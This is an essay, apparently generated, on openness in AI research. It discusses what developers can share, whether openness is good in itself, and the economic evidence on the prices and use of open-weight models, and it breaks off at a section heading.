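# Is Openness in AI Research Good in Itself? Near-Term Benefits and Strategic Risks

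## What does "openness" in AI research mean?

Openness in AI research means making some part of the work available to people outside the organisation that did it. A university group does this when it posts a paper online, and a company does it when it lets anyone download its chatbot. A company that publishes its forecast of what its systems will be able to do next year is open in a different way. AI researchers adopted the practice from academic science and open-source software, and many of them regard it as plainly good. Others hold that its value depends on what a developer shares and when, since anything that helps everybody build AI also helps those who build it carelessly.

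To build a modern AI model, developers write code that defines a neural network and a procedure for training it, then run that procedure on a huge collection of text, images or other data. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's output for a given input. The finished weights are a large file, and anyone who has the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model. But the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which over 100 experts contributed.

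### What a developer can share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna grouped much the same things as either technical information (papers, data, code) or strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board).

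On the technical side, scientific findings are the ideas: a new algorithm, an experimental result, an explanation of why a method works. Source code is the program that implements them, and it gives an outsider more information than the paper does. Krakovna pointed out that a published description is often not enough to reproduce a neural network's results, because they depend heavily on small adjustments to the training settings. Data means whatever the developer trained or tested the model on. Weights appear in neither author's list, probably because training was then far cheaper and a group with the code and the data could often retrain the model. They are now central to the debate because releasing them lets others use the trained model without paying to train it.

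A developer can also be open about strategic information. Openness about capabilities means sharing what its systems can do today and what it expects of the next ones. Openness about goals and governance means sharing what it is trying to build and who has the authority to stop it. Safety methods, such as ways of testing a model for dangerous behaviour, are hard to place in Krakovna's scheme because they are technical knowledge, but Bostrom treated them separately from ordinary science and code.

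Most of these items can be divided further. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) splits a model into datasets, code and weights, and then subdivides each. For example, it separates the code that runs a finished model from the code that trained it. Meta's Llama releases have included only the code that runs the model. Krakovna suggested dividing code more finely, so that a developer could let the public check a system's aim by publishing the part that specifies what it is optimising for, while withholding the part that does the optimising.

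Bostrom therefore described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees" rather than a yes-or-no property. He noted that even the most open laboratory at the time could have been more open, for example by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings.

### Open source, open weights and mediated access

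Public discussion tends to use the phrase "open source" for all of this. The phrase comes from software, and *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) traces its history. In the 1950s, users of commercial computers could read the source code. When companies began to withhold it, the free software movement of the 1980s campaigned for everyone's right to run, study, modify and share programs. The label "open source" came later, to keep the practice but drop the politics that put businesses off. The Open Source Initiative has maintained the official definition since 1998.

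With ordinary software, a developer secures those freedoms by publishing the source code under a licence that grants them. With an AI model, it is unclear what counts as the "source". Basdevant and colleagues ask whether it is the dataset that produced the weights or the weights themselves, which people usually modify. The Open Source Initiative published its definition in October 2024. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), the definition includes four freedoms, which are to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it. Paris and colleagues describe the definition as requiring developers to release code and parameters but only information about the data. Critics have objected that nobody can properly study a model without seeing its training data.

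Few well-known models meet even that standard. Most are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters but keeps the training code and data. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that are often both called "open". Completeness is how many of a model's 17 components the developer releases. Openness, as the paper defines it, is how freely the licence lets people use each one. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, came with weights, data and code but a licence that rules out certain uses. A model can also have a very permissive licence but include little besides its weights. White and colleagues criticise companies that call such releases "open source", a practice that critics have named openwashing. Some of the confusion comes from neglect, since by one count the paper cites, about 65%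 of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence.

Many developers release no weights and instead offer mediated access, where outsiders use the model through the developer's service. The table follows the levels of access in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and adds the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, as the example of full openness.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
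|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; only the developer runs the model | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model by training it further | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
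| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study the training process, within the licence's limits | BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | Models from the Allen Institute for AI |

Mediated access includes everything from a hosted application to fine-tuning through an API. Each request passes through servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

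Publishing the weights gives all of that up permanently, because there is no way to recall the copies people have made. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and post it again elsewhere. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself develops large models. It observes that many standard safety procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and that each of these needs a substitute once the weights are public. It also stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date, but nobody can undo the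 release. Theft would put a closed model in the same position as an open one, although no one had publicly confirmed a case of stolen weights by December 2025.

### One developer, open and closed at once

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows that a developer can be much more open in some ways than in others. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that they are released under Apache 2.0, a standard, permissive open-source licence, and uses them to introduce the difference between open weights and open source. OpenAI also disclosed some of its safety testing, reporting that even versions it had fine-tuned for harmful purposes stayed below its threshold for high capability.

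By contrast, outsiders can use OpenAI's flagship models only through its service, and they learn little about how the models work. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, gave OpenAI no points in the category that includes a model's size and architecture. Other models are not available to the public at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies have misgivings about ever releasing them. In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help companies coordinate a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Such a scheme would presumably depend on openness about capabilities, since companies would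 have to tell one another how their models score, but it would not require them to release any weights.

So there is no good answer to whether OpenAI is an open company. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also hard to classify. Both publish the weights of major models but scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 on the Stanford index, against an average of 41. The five open-weight developers in the index outscored the eight closed ones overall, so the different kinds of openness tend to occur together, but not reliably enough to infer one from another.

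### The question Bostrom asked

Bostrom's paper was in circulation by August 2016, when Krakovna cited it, and *Global Policy* published it in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on the subject, and he described his analysis as preliminary. He asked how a marginal increase in openness would affect the long-term impacts of AI, and whether society should expect to gain or lose by it. This question compares the current amount of openness with somewhat more of it, rather than total secrecy with total disclosure.

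He lists several kinds of openness, but unless he specifies otherwise, he uses the word to mean putting all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain, "continuously and as promptly as is practicable", and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. A laboratory that released its code two years late would not qualify. This default excludes openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals, which he discusses separately at the end, so his worries about sharing code should not be read as worries about sharing everything.

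The paper looks at three time horizons. In the short term, the issue is how quickly existing techniques spread. The medium term is long enough for new research to reach practical use, so the incentive to invest in research also matters. Bostrom gives most of his attention to the long term, which concerns the arrival of extremely advanced AI. He considers whether openness would speed up development, make the race between developers closer, or draw more outsiders into the work.

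People use several terms for AI of that kind. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The term refers to effects, so many fairly ordinary systems could qualify if together they took over most office work and research. Superintelligence is defined by ability, and means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom is mainly concerned with superintelligence, though he includes AI at a generally human level.

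He judges long-term effects by how they bear on two problems. The control problem is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. This is hard partly because developers train a model and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever gains power from advanced AI uses that power for the common good. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a perfectly obedient system would still serve a dictator, and even the best-intentioned government could lose control of a system it did not understand.

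### Publishing in 2016 and in late 2026

When Bostrom wrote, a year after OpenAI was founded, most leading developers worked with what he called a high but not maximal degree of openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results at conferences and posted them on preprint servers, sometimes with the code. All four companies had also released open-source machine learning platforms. Staff and interns moved between employers and took ideas with them.

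Companies have since become more selective about what they publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five large AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined, in data covering 2014 to 2024. The remaining industry papers document their methods better than earlier ones did. One explanation is that companies now mainly publish work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

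Younger companies often publish nothing in the scientific literature. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis of 317 privately held AI companies, each worth over a billion dollars. More than half had never had a researcher as first or corresponding author of a paper or preprint. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had been lead authors on five or more. The contrast with 2016 is less sharp than it appears from these figures, because Bostrom's examples were large listed companies rather than private ones. The study also did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work. Still, companies have an understandable commercial reason not to publish. In 2017 Google published the neural network design on which today's language models are based, and although it patented parts of the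 technology, one AI ethicist remarked that nobody paid Google for it.

The average score on the Stanford index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, partly because Stanford CRFM introduced stricter indicators in the 2025 edition.

The strongest models are now closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that in early December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading publicly available model. The comparison excludes any models that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals have built but not released.

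## Is openness good in itself, or only for what it brings?

Bostrom judged openness by its effects on the long-term future. Many researchers would say this leaves something out, because they think scientists ought to share their results whether or not much depends on it. If they are right, there is a reason against secrecy apart from its effects, and a developer that withholds its work has one more thing to justify.

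### Three ways to value openness

Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, happiness being the usual example, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings, as money is. Intrinsic value can be outweighed. A person can believe that happiness is good in itself and still give some of it up to keep a promise. Critics of openness often show only that it has drawbacks, but it could have drawbacks and still be intrinsically good.

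In 2024 the philosopher Carlos Santana, in *The Value of Openness in Open Science*, proposed treating openness as a governing value. Scientific communities care about many things, including accuracy, simplicity, usefulness, collegiality and fair credit, and governing values are the ones they consistently rank near the top. Santana thinks openness has recently become one of them. Governing values conflict, so it rarely makes sense to maximise any single one. Few scientists want theories to be as simple as possible whatever the loss of accuracy, and Santana thinks they should treat openness the same way. His proposal concerns how much weight openness should get in decisions and does not address where its value comes from, so people who disagree about whether openness is good in itself could still accept it.

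One way to test whether openness is good in itself is to compare two imaginary research programmes with identical consequences. They make the same discoveries at the same time, with the same benefits, accidents and level of public trust, but one posts its papers and code on a public website while the other keeps them on a locked server. Since people learning something is itself a consequence, we must also assume that nobody ever visits the website. Is the first programme still better?

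It is hard to see why the open programme would be better. The example leaves out most of what people admire in open science, such as strangers catching mistakes or building on a result. Some readers will still prefer the open programme, but that may be habit, because in real life people read public archives and locked servers sometimes contain something embarrassing. Intuitions about such an artificial case are weak evidence either way. The example also compares only outcomes. A defender of openness could agree that these are equally good and still insist that the secretive programme wronged someone by withholding what it owed them.

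### Openness as a norm of science

The best-known account of such a duty is *The Normative Structure of Science*, in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold one another to. One norm, which he called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, is that findings belong to the community. The discoverer earns recognition but has no special right to control how others use the discovery. Secrecy breaks this norm even when the motive is innocent. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but felt that such a man was "selfish and anti-social".

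Merton was describing what scientists believe, though this can look like valuing openness for its own sake. He also explained that scientists have these norms because they help science extend reliable knowledge. Scientists follow them partly because they work and partly because they think them "right and good". Elsewhere in the essay, Merton recalled that early natural philosophers had to defend research as economically useful and as a way to glorify God. After science had succeeded for a long time, people came to treat it as its own justification. The same could easily have happened to openness, though Merton was not discussing it there. Researchers may come to see a rule that has served them well for centuries as a moral truth, whether or not it is one.

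*Transparency and openness are ethical* (2021) tries to derive the duty more directly from another of Merton's norms, universalism, under which scientists judge a claim by the evidence and not by who made it. If researchers withhold their data and code, readers have to trust the researchers' authority instead. On this view, openness is part of what makes a result scientific, and faster discovery is a further benefit. But the duty still depends on the need for checking, and independent inspectors could meet some of that need by examining the data and code confidentially, without public release.

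Another question is whether the norm binds companies. Merton thought it incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he noted that some scientists took out patents to keep their work available to the public. AI companies' products build on decades of research that other people published, which weakens any claim by these companies that they never joined the scientific community on those terms.

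### Kantrowitz's "weapon of openness"

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, argued that secrecy damages the judgement of those who practise it. Kantrowitz (1989) took the phrase "weapon of openness" from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to be more open about nuclear weapons. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that such access also helps adversaries, but claimed that an open society gains more than they do, at least in a long peacetime rivalry over military technology.

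Kantrowitz's explanation starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science progresses by trying out ideas and eliminating errors. Anyone can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing somebody important, but powerful people have money or a reputation at stake in what Kantrowitz called cherished errors. In open science, critics attack these errors in journals and at meetings, while in a secret project the dispute usually becomes a political fight that the stronger side wins, even if both sides use technical language.

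Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts institutions gradually. An official finds that classifying a report hides a failure or protects a budget, and colleagues who see the tactic succeed begin to copy it. Kantrowitz cited a 1982 executive order in which President Reagan forbade officials to use classification to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency or to avoid embarrassment. Kantrowitz took these prohibitions as a guide to how officials actually abuse secrecy.

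Kantrowitz's argument does not require openness to be valuable in itself, and he allowed exceptions. He did not object to hiding the positions of submarines. For the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, he wanted the basic science of telling warheads from decoys to be public but the design of any particular decoy to stay secret. He also thought secrecy could work for a short time in an emergency, because a new organisation, like those created at the start of the Second World War, has not yet learned to abuse it. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* explains that he expected a secretive state to gain at first but eventually do worse than if it had stayed open.

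The evidence for that prediction is weak. Kantrowitz pointed out that technology developed fastest in the most open societies, but those societies differed from others in many ways. His best example comes from cryptography, where a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that even a small open programme can find things that large secret ones miss. The main question is whether the damage from secrecy keeps growing. If it levels off, an organisation might reasonably accept it to protect something important, and the NSA has worked in secret since the 1950s without obviously collapsing. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it could apply to companies as well as governments. Executives who have staked a product launch on a model being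 safe also have a cherished belief, and employees may find it hard to challenge if outsiders cannot see the test results.

### When openness backfires

Other scholars have questioned the ideal of openness by studying how researchers practise it. In *How Does One “Open” Science?*, Levin and Leonelli (2016) set out to challenge the assumption that openness is "an intrinsically positive goal for science". Their evidence included interviews with 22 heads of research groups in systems biology, synthetic biology and bioinformatics at 11 British institutions. They chose these interviewees for their involvement in open science, so the doubts about openness came largely from its supporters.

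One of them had spent years breeding genetically modified mice. He was unsure whether to share them before or after publishing, and whether other groups needed raw or annotated data. He wanted others to be able to reuse the materials without destroying his ability to do original work. He also worried that the junior researchers might suffer if rivals could use the mice at once. British research funding rewarded papers, so neither he nor his staff could expect much formal credit for sharing anything else. He could not have settled any of these questions by following a general rule to be open.

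In later work, Leonelli kept the ideal of openness but redefined it. In *Philosophy of Open Science*, Leonelli (2023) dismissed naïve calls for "openness for its own sake" and argued that openness should mean building well-chosen connections between groups of researchers, rather than sharing as many files as possible. Leonelli also co-edited a 2026 special issue of *Social Epistemology* that continues the discussion. Rubin describes the issue in *(Re)Conceptualizing Open Science's "Openness"*.

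Santana's criticism is about knowledge itself. He sets aside the familiar ethical limits on openness and argues that too much of it can make the science worse:

- Shared standards make data easier to combine, but they are hard to change later. When mineralogists adopted new naming rules in 1959, they had to keep many old names that broke the rules.
- Errors can spread along with knowledge. Under some conditions, a community that shares everything settles on a wrong answer too early.
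- Fear of being misunderstood can distort experts' judgement. One review of 40 years of research found that breaking up a habitat, as distinct from destroying it, tends to increase biodiversity. Researchers had played this down, and the reviewer blamed their fear of misinterpretation.
- Outsiders may misuse tools they do not understand. Primatologists borrowed methods for building evolutionary trees and sometimes applied them where they were unreliable.
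- Hostile groups may exploit open data. If residents publish measurements of local pollution, the polluter can best afford a statistician to cast doubt on them.

The last of these is hypothetical, and Santana concedes that his cases do not show that experts commonly bend their judgement to suit the public. As a remedy for misused tools, he suggests sometimes releasing code only on request, because the emails let researchers explain the code's limits and may start a collaboration. This resembles mediated access to an AI model, though on a much smaller scale.

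Researchers also have more ordinary reasons for secrecy. In *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2005), David Resnik lists protecting priority, credit and intellectual property, safeguarding the privacy of research participants, and reducing threats to security. Secrecy about priority, credit and intellectual property mainly protects the researcher, and is often unnecessary after publication. Secrecy for privacy or security protects other people and may be justified for much longer. Codes of conduct already reflect the conflict between openness and secrecy. *Value pluralism in research integrity* quotes an Australian code's instruction to communicate findings openly, alongside Brazilian directives under which team members keep partial results confidential until they publish, unless their colleagues agree otherwise.

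These cases refute the view that research should always be as open as possible. Openness could still be good in itself, since something good in itself can have bad side effects. Santana himself calls openness "an unquestionable good". The example of the two programmes gives a better reason to doubt its intrinsic value, because so little value seems to remain once the effects of openness are set aside.

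### Are people entitled to know?

A claim about what developers owe to others may remain. Leading AI companies are trying to build technology that could change how nearly everyone works and lives, and most of those people have no part in the decision. It seems wrong for a few companies to decide for everybody, even if they decide well. Nobody can take part in a decision they know nothing about, so developers owe the public some information about what they are doing.

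Unlike the earlier arguments, this one does not depend on the consequences of openness. A patient whose surgeon operates without asking has a legitimate complaint, even if the operation succeeds and she would have agreed to it. Similarly, a secretive AI programme could produce an excellent result and still deny people the chance to object.

Democracies already expect some openness from their governments. Jasanoff (2006) observes that US statutes have steadily expanded the public's right to know and assess the information behind official decisions. *Security Classification of Information* explains that without such access, officials claim inside knowledge and citizens have to accept their conclusions, which can undermine the government's legitimacy.

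One objection is that governments act in their citizens' name and companies do not, so a company may keep secrets, as a soft-drink company does with its recipe. But people can refuse a soft drink, and they could not opt out of an economy or a balance of power that AI had transformed. The size of the effect and the fact that nobody can avoid it seem to matter more than who owns the laboratory. A second objection is that people are entitled to a say, and openness is only a means to that. This is correct, so the argument does not strictly show that openness has intrinsic value. But it does give developers a reason to be open that still holds when secrecy would produce slightly better results, which is probably all that many defenders of intrinsic value wanted.

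The entitlement most clearly covers the facts that voters and legislators would need: what a developer's systems can do, what it plans to build, what dangers it has found and who has the authority to stop it.

The case for releasing weights is weaker. Most people can learn nothing about a company's plans from a file of billions of numbers. Specialists can learn more, but most people who download weights want to use the model, not find out what its developer is planning. Because the release is permanent, a company that publishes weights also decides for everyone who might suffer from their misuse. People's entitlement to a say could therefore count against a release that nobody else had agreed to. The case for releasing code falls somewhere in between. Outsiders may need parts of it to check a developer's claims, as Krakovna suggested for the part that specifies a system's aim, but confidential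 inspection might sometimes be enough.

A supporter of open weights could answer that people need more than information to have influence. People who can run and adapt a model themselves depend less on the company that made it. This is a serious point about the concentration of power, but it needs evidence about who would gain power from a release, because the right to know does not establish it.

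### End or means: the 2026 workshop

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* offers some evidence of how people who work on these questions think about them. Its researchers ran a two-day workshop for which 75 people registered. Just over half came from universities, a fifth from civil society and non-profits, and about 15% from industry, and most were based in the United States. After a day of talks and panels, participants worked in groups of seven to nine. Each group imagined the world it wanted in ten years, proposed actions to bring it about, and listed research questions. The organisers chose not to seek consensus.

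The groups wanted broadly similar futures, but their proposals conflicted. Some treated openness as an end to maximise, while others valued it as a means to fairness, community benefit or a wider distribution of power. One proposal was a "safe harbor for open developers" to protect them from legal penalties for releasing a model, while another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harms. One group wrote both that openness is compulsory and that systems should be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities".

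The paper links the safe harbour to valuing openness as an end and liability to valuing it as a means, but this link is doubtful. Someone who cares only about results might want a safe harbour because lawsuits would deter useful releases, and someone who thinks openness is good in itself could still want careless developers to pay for the damage they cause. One group also wrote "open = unbiased". This is a claim about what openness brings, and it is unreliable because a model with public weights can be as biased as any other.

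The researchers inferred the split mostly from proposals that were hard to reconcile rather than from open disagreement. They did not count how many participants held each view, and several of the researchers had taken part in the workshop. So the study shows that both ways of thinking occur among people who work on open AI, but not how common either is. The researchers also note that while the matter remains unsettled, companies can defend almost any degree of openness by appealing to one respectable set of values or another.

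### Keeping a strong presumption

A developer who values openness only for what it brings can still presume in favour of it, publishing unless there is a good enough reason not to. Research institutions already have such rules. *Working with Research Integrity*, a guide for research organisations also known as the Bonn PRINTEGER Statement, asks them to justify explicitly any confidentiality in publicly funded work. Its motto is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* quotes a similar US policy from 1985, under which fundamental research was to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", with exceptions made through security classification or export controls.

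The main argument for a presumption of openness is that a developer is poorly placed to judge each publication separately. It has to rely on its own estimates and often has a commercial interest in the answer. Outsiders may be unable to correct it, because the facts they would need are the ones it wants to withhold. The harm from secrecy is also easy to overlook, because a developer can more readily imagine a competitor using its results than an unknown outsider finding its mistake. Requiring a stated reason for secrecy counteracts some of this bias, which may get worse with time for the reasons Kantrowitz gives.

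The presumption in favor of openness should be strongest for plans, capabilities and known dangers, because the public is entitled to know about them and disclosure also has practical benefits. A company that wants to conceal these should have to convince an outside party, such as a regulator or an independent auditor. For code and weights, the presumption depends more on experience with earlier releases, which may be a poor guide to a much more capable model. Favoring openness when the arguments are evenly balanced is also riskier for weights, because a mistaken release is permanent.

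## What does wide access deliver in the near term?

When a developer releases code or weights, the most immediate effect is that more people can use them. Economists have a standard explanation for why this is valuable, and since 2025 they have also had data on how people use open models.

### Why a price shuts people out

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, as with a sandwich. Bostrom pointed out that software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival, so making them freely available lets more people use them at little cost per additional user. Model weights are non-rival too, but the computing time needed to run the model is rival.

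Static efficiency means getting the most benefit from things that already exist. For a non-rival good, this requires a price no higher than the marginal cost. A higher price turns away people who would gain more from using the good than their use would cost.

Suppose five organisations each have a job for a language model that would take a billion tokens a year, a token being a piece of text about as long as a short word. A company sells access to a closed model at $1.86 per million tokens, so each job costs $1,860. The computing for each job costs only $230, or $0.23 per million tokens. If the company published the model's weights, competing hosts would push the price down to about that level. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives $1.86 and $0.23 as the average prices for closed and open models in summer 2025. The number of organisations and the size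 of their jobs are invented.

| | Most it would pay | Gain at $1,860 | Gain at $230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $5,000 | $3,140 | $4,770 |
| Law firm | $3,000 | $1,140 | $2,770 |
| Translation agency | $1,500 | Does not buy | $1,270 |
| School | $800 | Does not buy | $570 |
| Village clinic | $150 | Does not buy | Does not buy |
| Developer's margin | | $3,260 | $0 |
| Total gain | | $7,540 | $9,380 |

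At the higher price, the agency and the school go without, and society loses the $1,840 of benefit they would have had, which economists call a deadweight loss. The release makes users as a group $5,100 better off, but $3,260 of that is money the developer used to receive. A study that reports only what users save will therefore overstate the gain to society.

The company could recover some of the loss without publishing anything, for instance by giving schools a discount or selling a smaller, cheaper model. The example also assumes that the model already exists, and does not address whether the company would have trained it without expecting the $3,260.

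The clinic misses out in both cases. It can pay only $150, though the benefit to its patients may be worth far more. Such calculations measure benefit by what people will pay, so they give little weight to the poor.

### What open-source software is worth

The largest estimates of the value of openness concern ordinary software. In a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, explains that they got the second figure by multiplying the cost of each package by the number of companies using it. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first, which gives an idea of how widely a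 good can spread when one company's use leaves no less for others. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou added the $8.8 trillion to the $3.4 trillion that companies spent on software in 2020, and concluded that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source.

Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry, objected that companies would not each rebuild the same programs, because someone would write each program once and sell it. The working paper gives a figure of $177 million for this case in an appendix, and Whitacre inferred from it that companies would spend almost nothing extra.

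His objection to the claim about spending is a good one, but $177 million is also hard to take literally, since it is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the software once. Spending also leaves out anyone who would have gone without a program rather than pay for it. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the same estimate, depending on assumptions. The foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the research. The work makes a good case that sharing software avoids an enormous amount of duplicated effort, but none of the totals is reliable enough to quote on its own.

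*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have looked at the economic impact of advanced open-weight models. It uses research on open science and open-source software to infer that these models are probably beneficial. That research includes an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. The inference depends on open-weight models having economic effects similar to those of open-source software.

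### The price and use of open models

More direct evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models, including open models run by competing hosting companies. Nagle and Yue collected its daily prices and usage from May to September 2025 and matched them with test scores. Open models cost 87% less per token on average and scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The average time open models took to catch up with new closed ones fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

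Competition between hosts probably explains much of the price gap. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the same score on a broad index of ability and again found the open ones 87% cheaper.

Yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue ran a simulation that moved each closed model's use, week by week, to an open model that was cheaper and did better on a test, whenever one existed. Average prices fell by about 70%. OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the market, and scaling up the result gave $24.8 billion in missed savings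 for 2025. Compared with the cheapest closed models that were at least as good, open models actually saved their users only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

The $24.8 billion figure needs several qualifications. Some buyers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability, the cost of adapting their software or having an established company to hold responsible. Others may not have known a better option existed. Nagle and Yue cannot tell these explanations apart. Some buyers could also have saved money just by switching to a newer closed model. Much of the saving would be a transfer from developers to users, like the $3,260 in the example. Because the simulation holds usage fixed, it also leaves out everyone the higher price had shut out, even though they are central to the economic case for openness.

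Demirer and colleagues provide a little evidence about those people. When one host cut its price for a model by 10%, use of the model through that host rose by slightly more than 10%. Some of the extra use presumably came from rival hosts, so total AI use would have risen by less. This suggests that lower prices bring in some new use fairly quickly, but not a large amount. However, the estimate relies on how existing customers respond to day-to-day price changes, so it would not include a school that has never considered using AI.

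Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July, even as their total use almost tripled. The other 77% included closed models from other developers as well as open models. In an undated post, the investor Tunguz puts the open-weight share at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. So at least part of the neglect of open models that Nagle and Yue found was temporary.

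Token shares can exaggerate the importance of open models, though. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concludes that closed models tend to be used for high-value work and open models for high-volume, lower-value work. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are disproportionately young technology companies, and nearly half of recent use was for programming.

Not every open model is cheap, either. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier whose weights it planned to publish, at prices similar to those of closed models. K3 also used about twice as many tokens as the typical model to complete a standard set of tests. The full set cost $2,437 with K3, compared with $5,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $640 for xAI's Grok 4.5. The 2025 studies relied on prices per token, which don't reflect how many tokens each model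 uses. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) instead measured the cost of whole tasks and found that the open model GLM-5.3-flash matched the best closed models for less than a tenth of the cost. This result comes from a single benchmark of 50 tasks and held only when the models could take as many turns as they needed.

### What a downloaded model allows

All use on OpenRouter goes through a provider's servers, so these figures do not capture the further benefits to people and organisations that download a model and run it themselves.

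One benefit is privacy. Tse and colleagues point to cases where sensitive data must stay on particular premises, or where there is no reliable internet connection. A hospital could run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. This is true even if the model comes from abroad, although Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed foreign agents could still intercept their queries. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment, and two of the three that performed best for their price were open-weight. A cluster of more cautious open models made serious errors in about 4% to 8% of cases, against 21% for the more aggressive closed ones. These results suggest that a hospital would not necessarily have to accept worse advice in return for privacy, though they do not show that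 any of the models is ready to treat patients.

Users can also adapt a downloaded model by training it further. Tse and colleagues mention languages with little written material, regional needs and specialised professional work, which a large company might neglect because they have too few customers. With public weights, a university or local business can do the training itself, without persuading the original developer that it would be profitable. Some closed developers offer fine-tuning too, but they decide which models to include and for how long.

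For scientists, the main advantage of a downloaded model is that it does not change. If a company replaces a hosted model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it exactly. With a downloaded model, another group can run the same test years later and can examine the weights directly, which also helps outside safety research. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the weights alone are not enough to reproduce the model's training.

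Finally, users have some protection against a supplier that raises its prices, changes its rules or closes. According to Taboga, early users of open-source software likewise did not want to depend on one company's plans or survival. He also reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Being able to leave can also help customers who stay, because it gives the supplier a reason to keep prices down.

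Tse and colleagues list most of these benefits without measuring them. Z.AI, which co-produced their framework, also publishes open-weight models. The benefits are plausible, and for an organisation that legally cannot send its data elsewhere, a downloadable model may be the only kind it can use. But it is unclear how many organisations are in that position.

### Who can use the weights?

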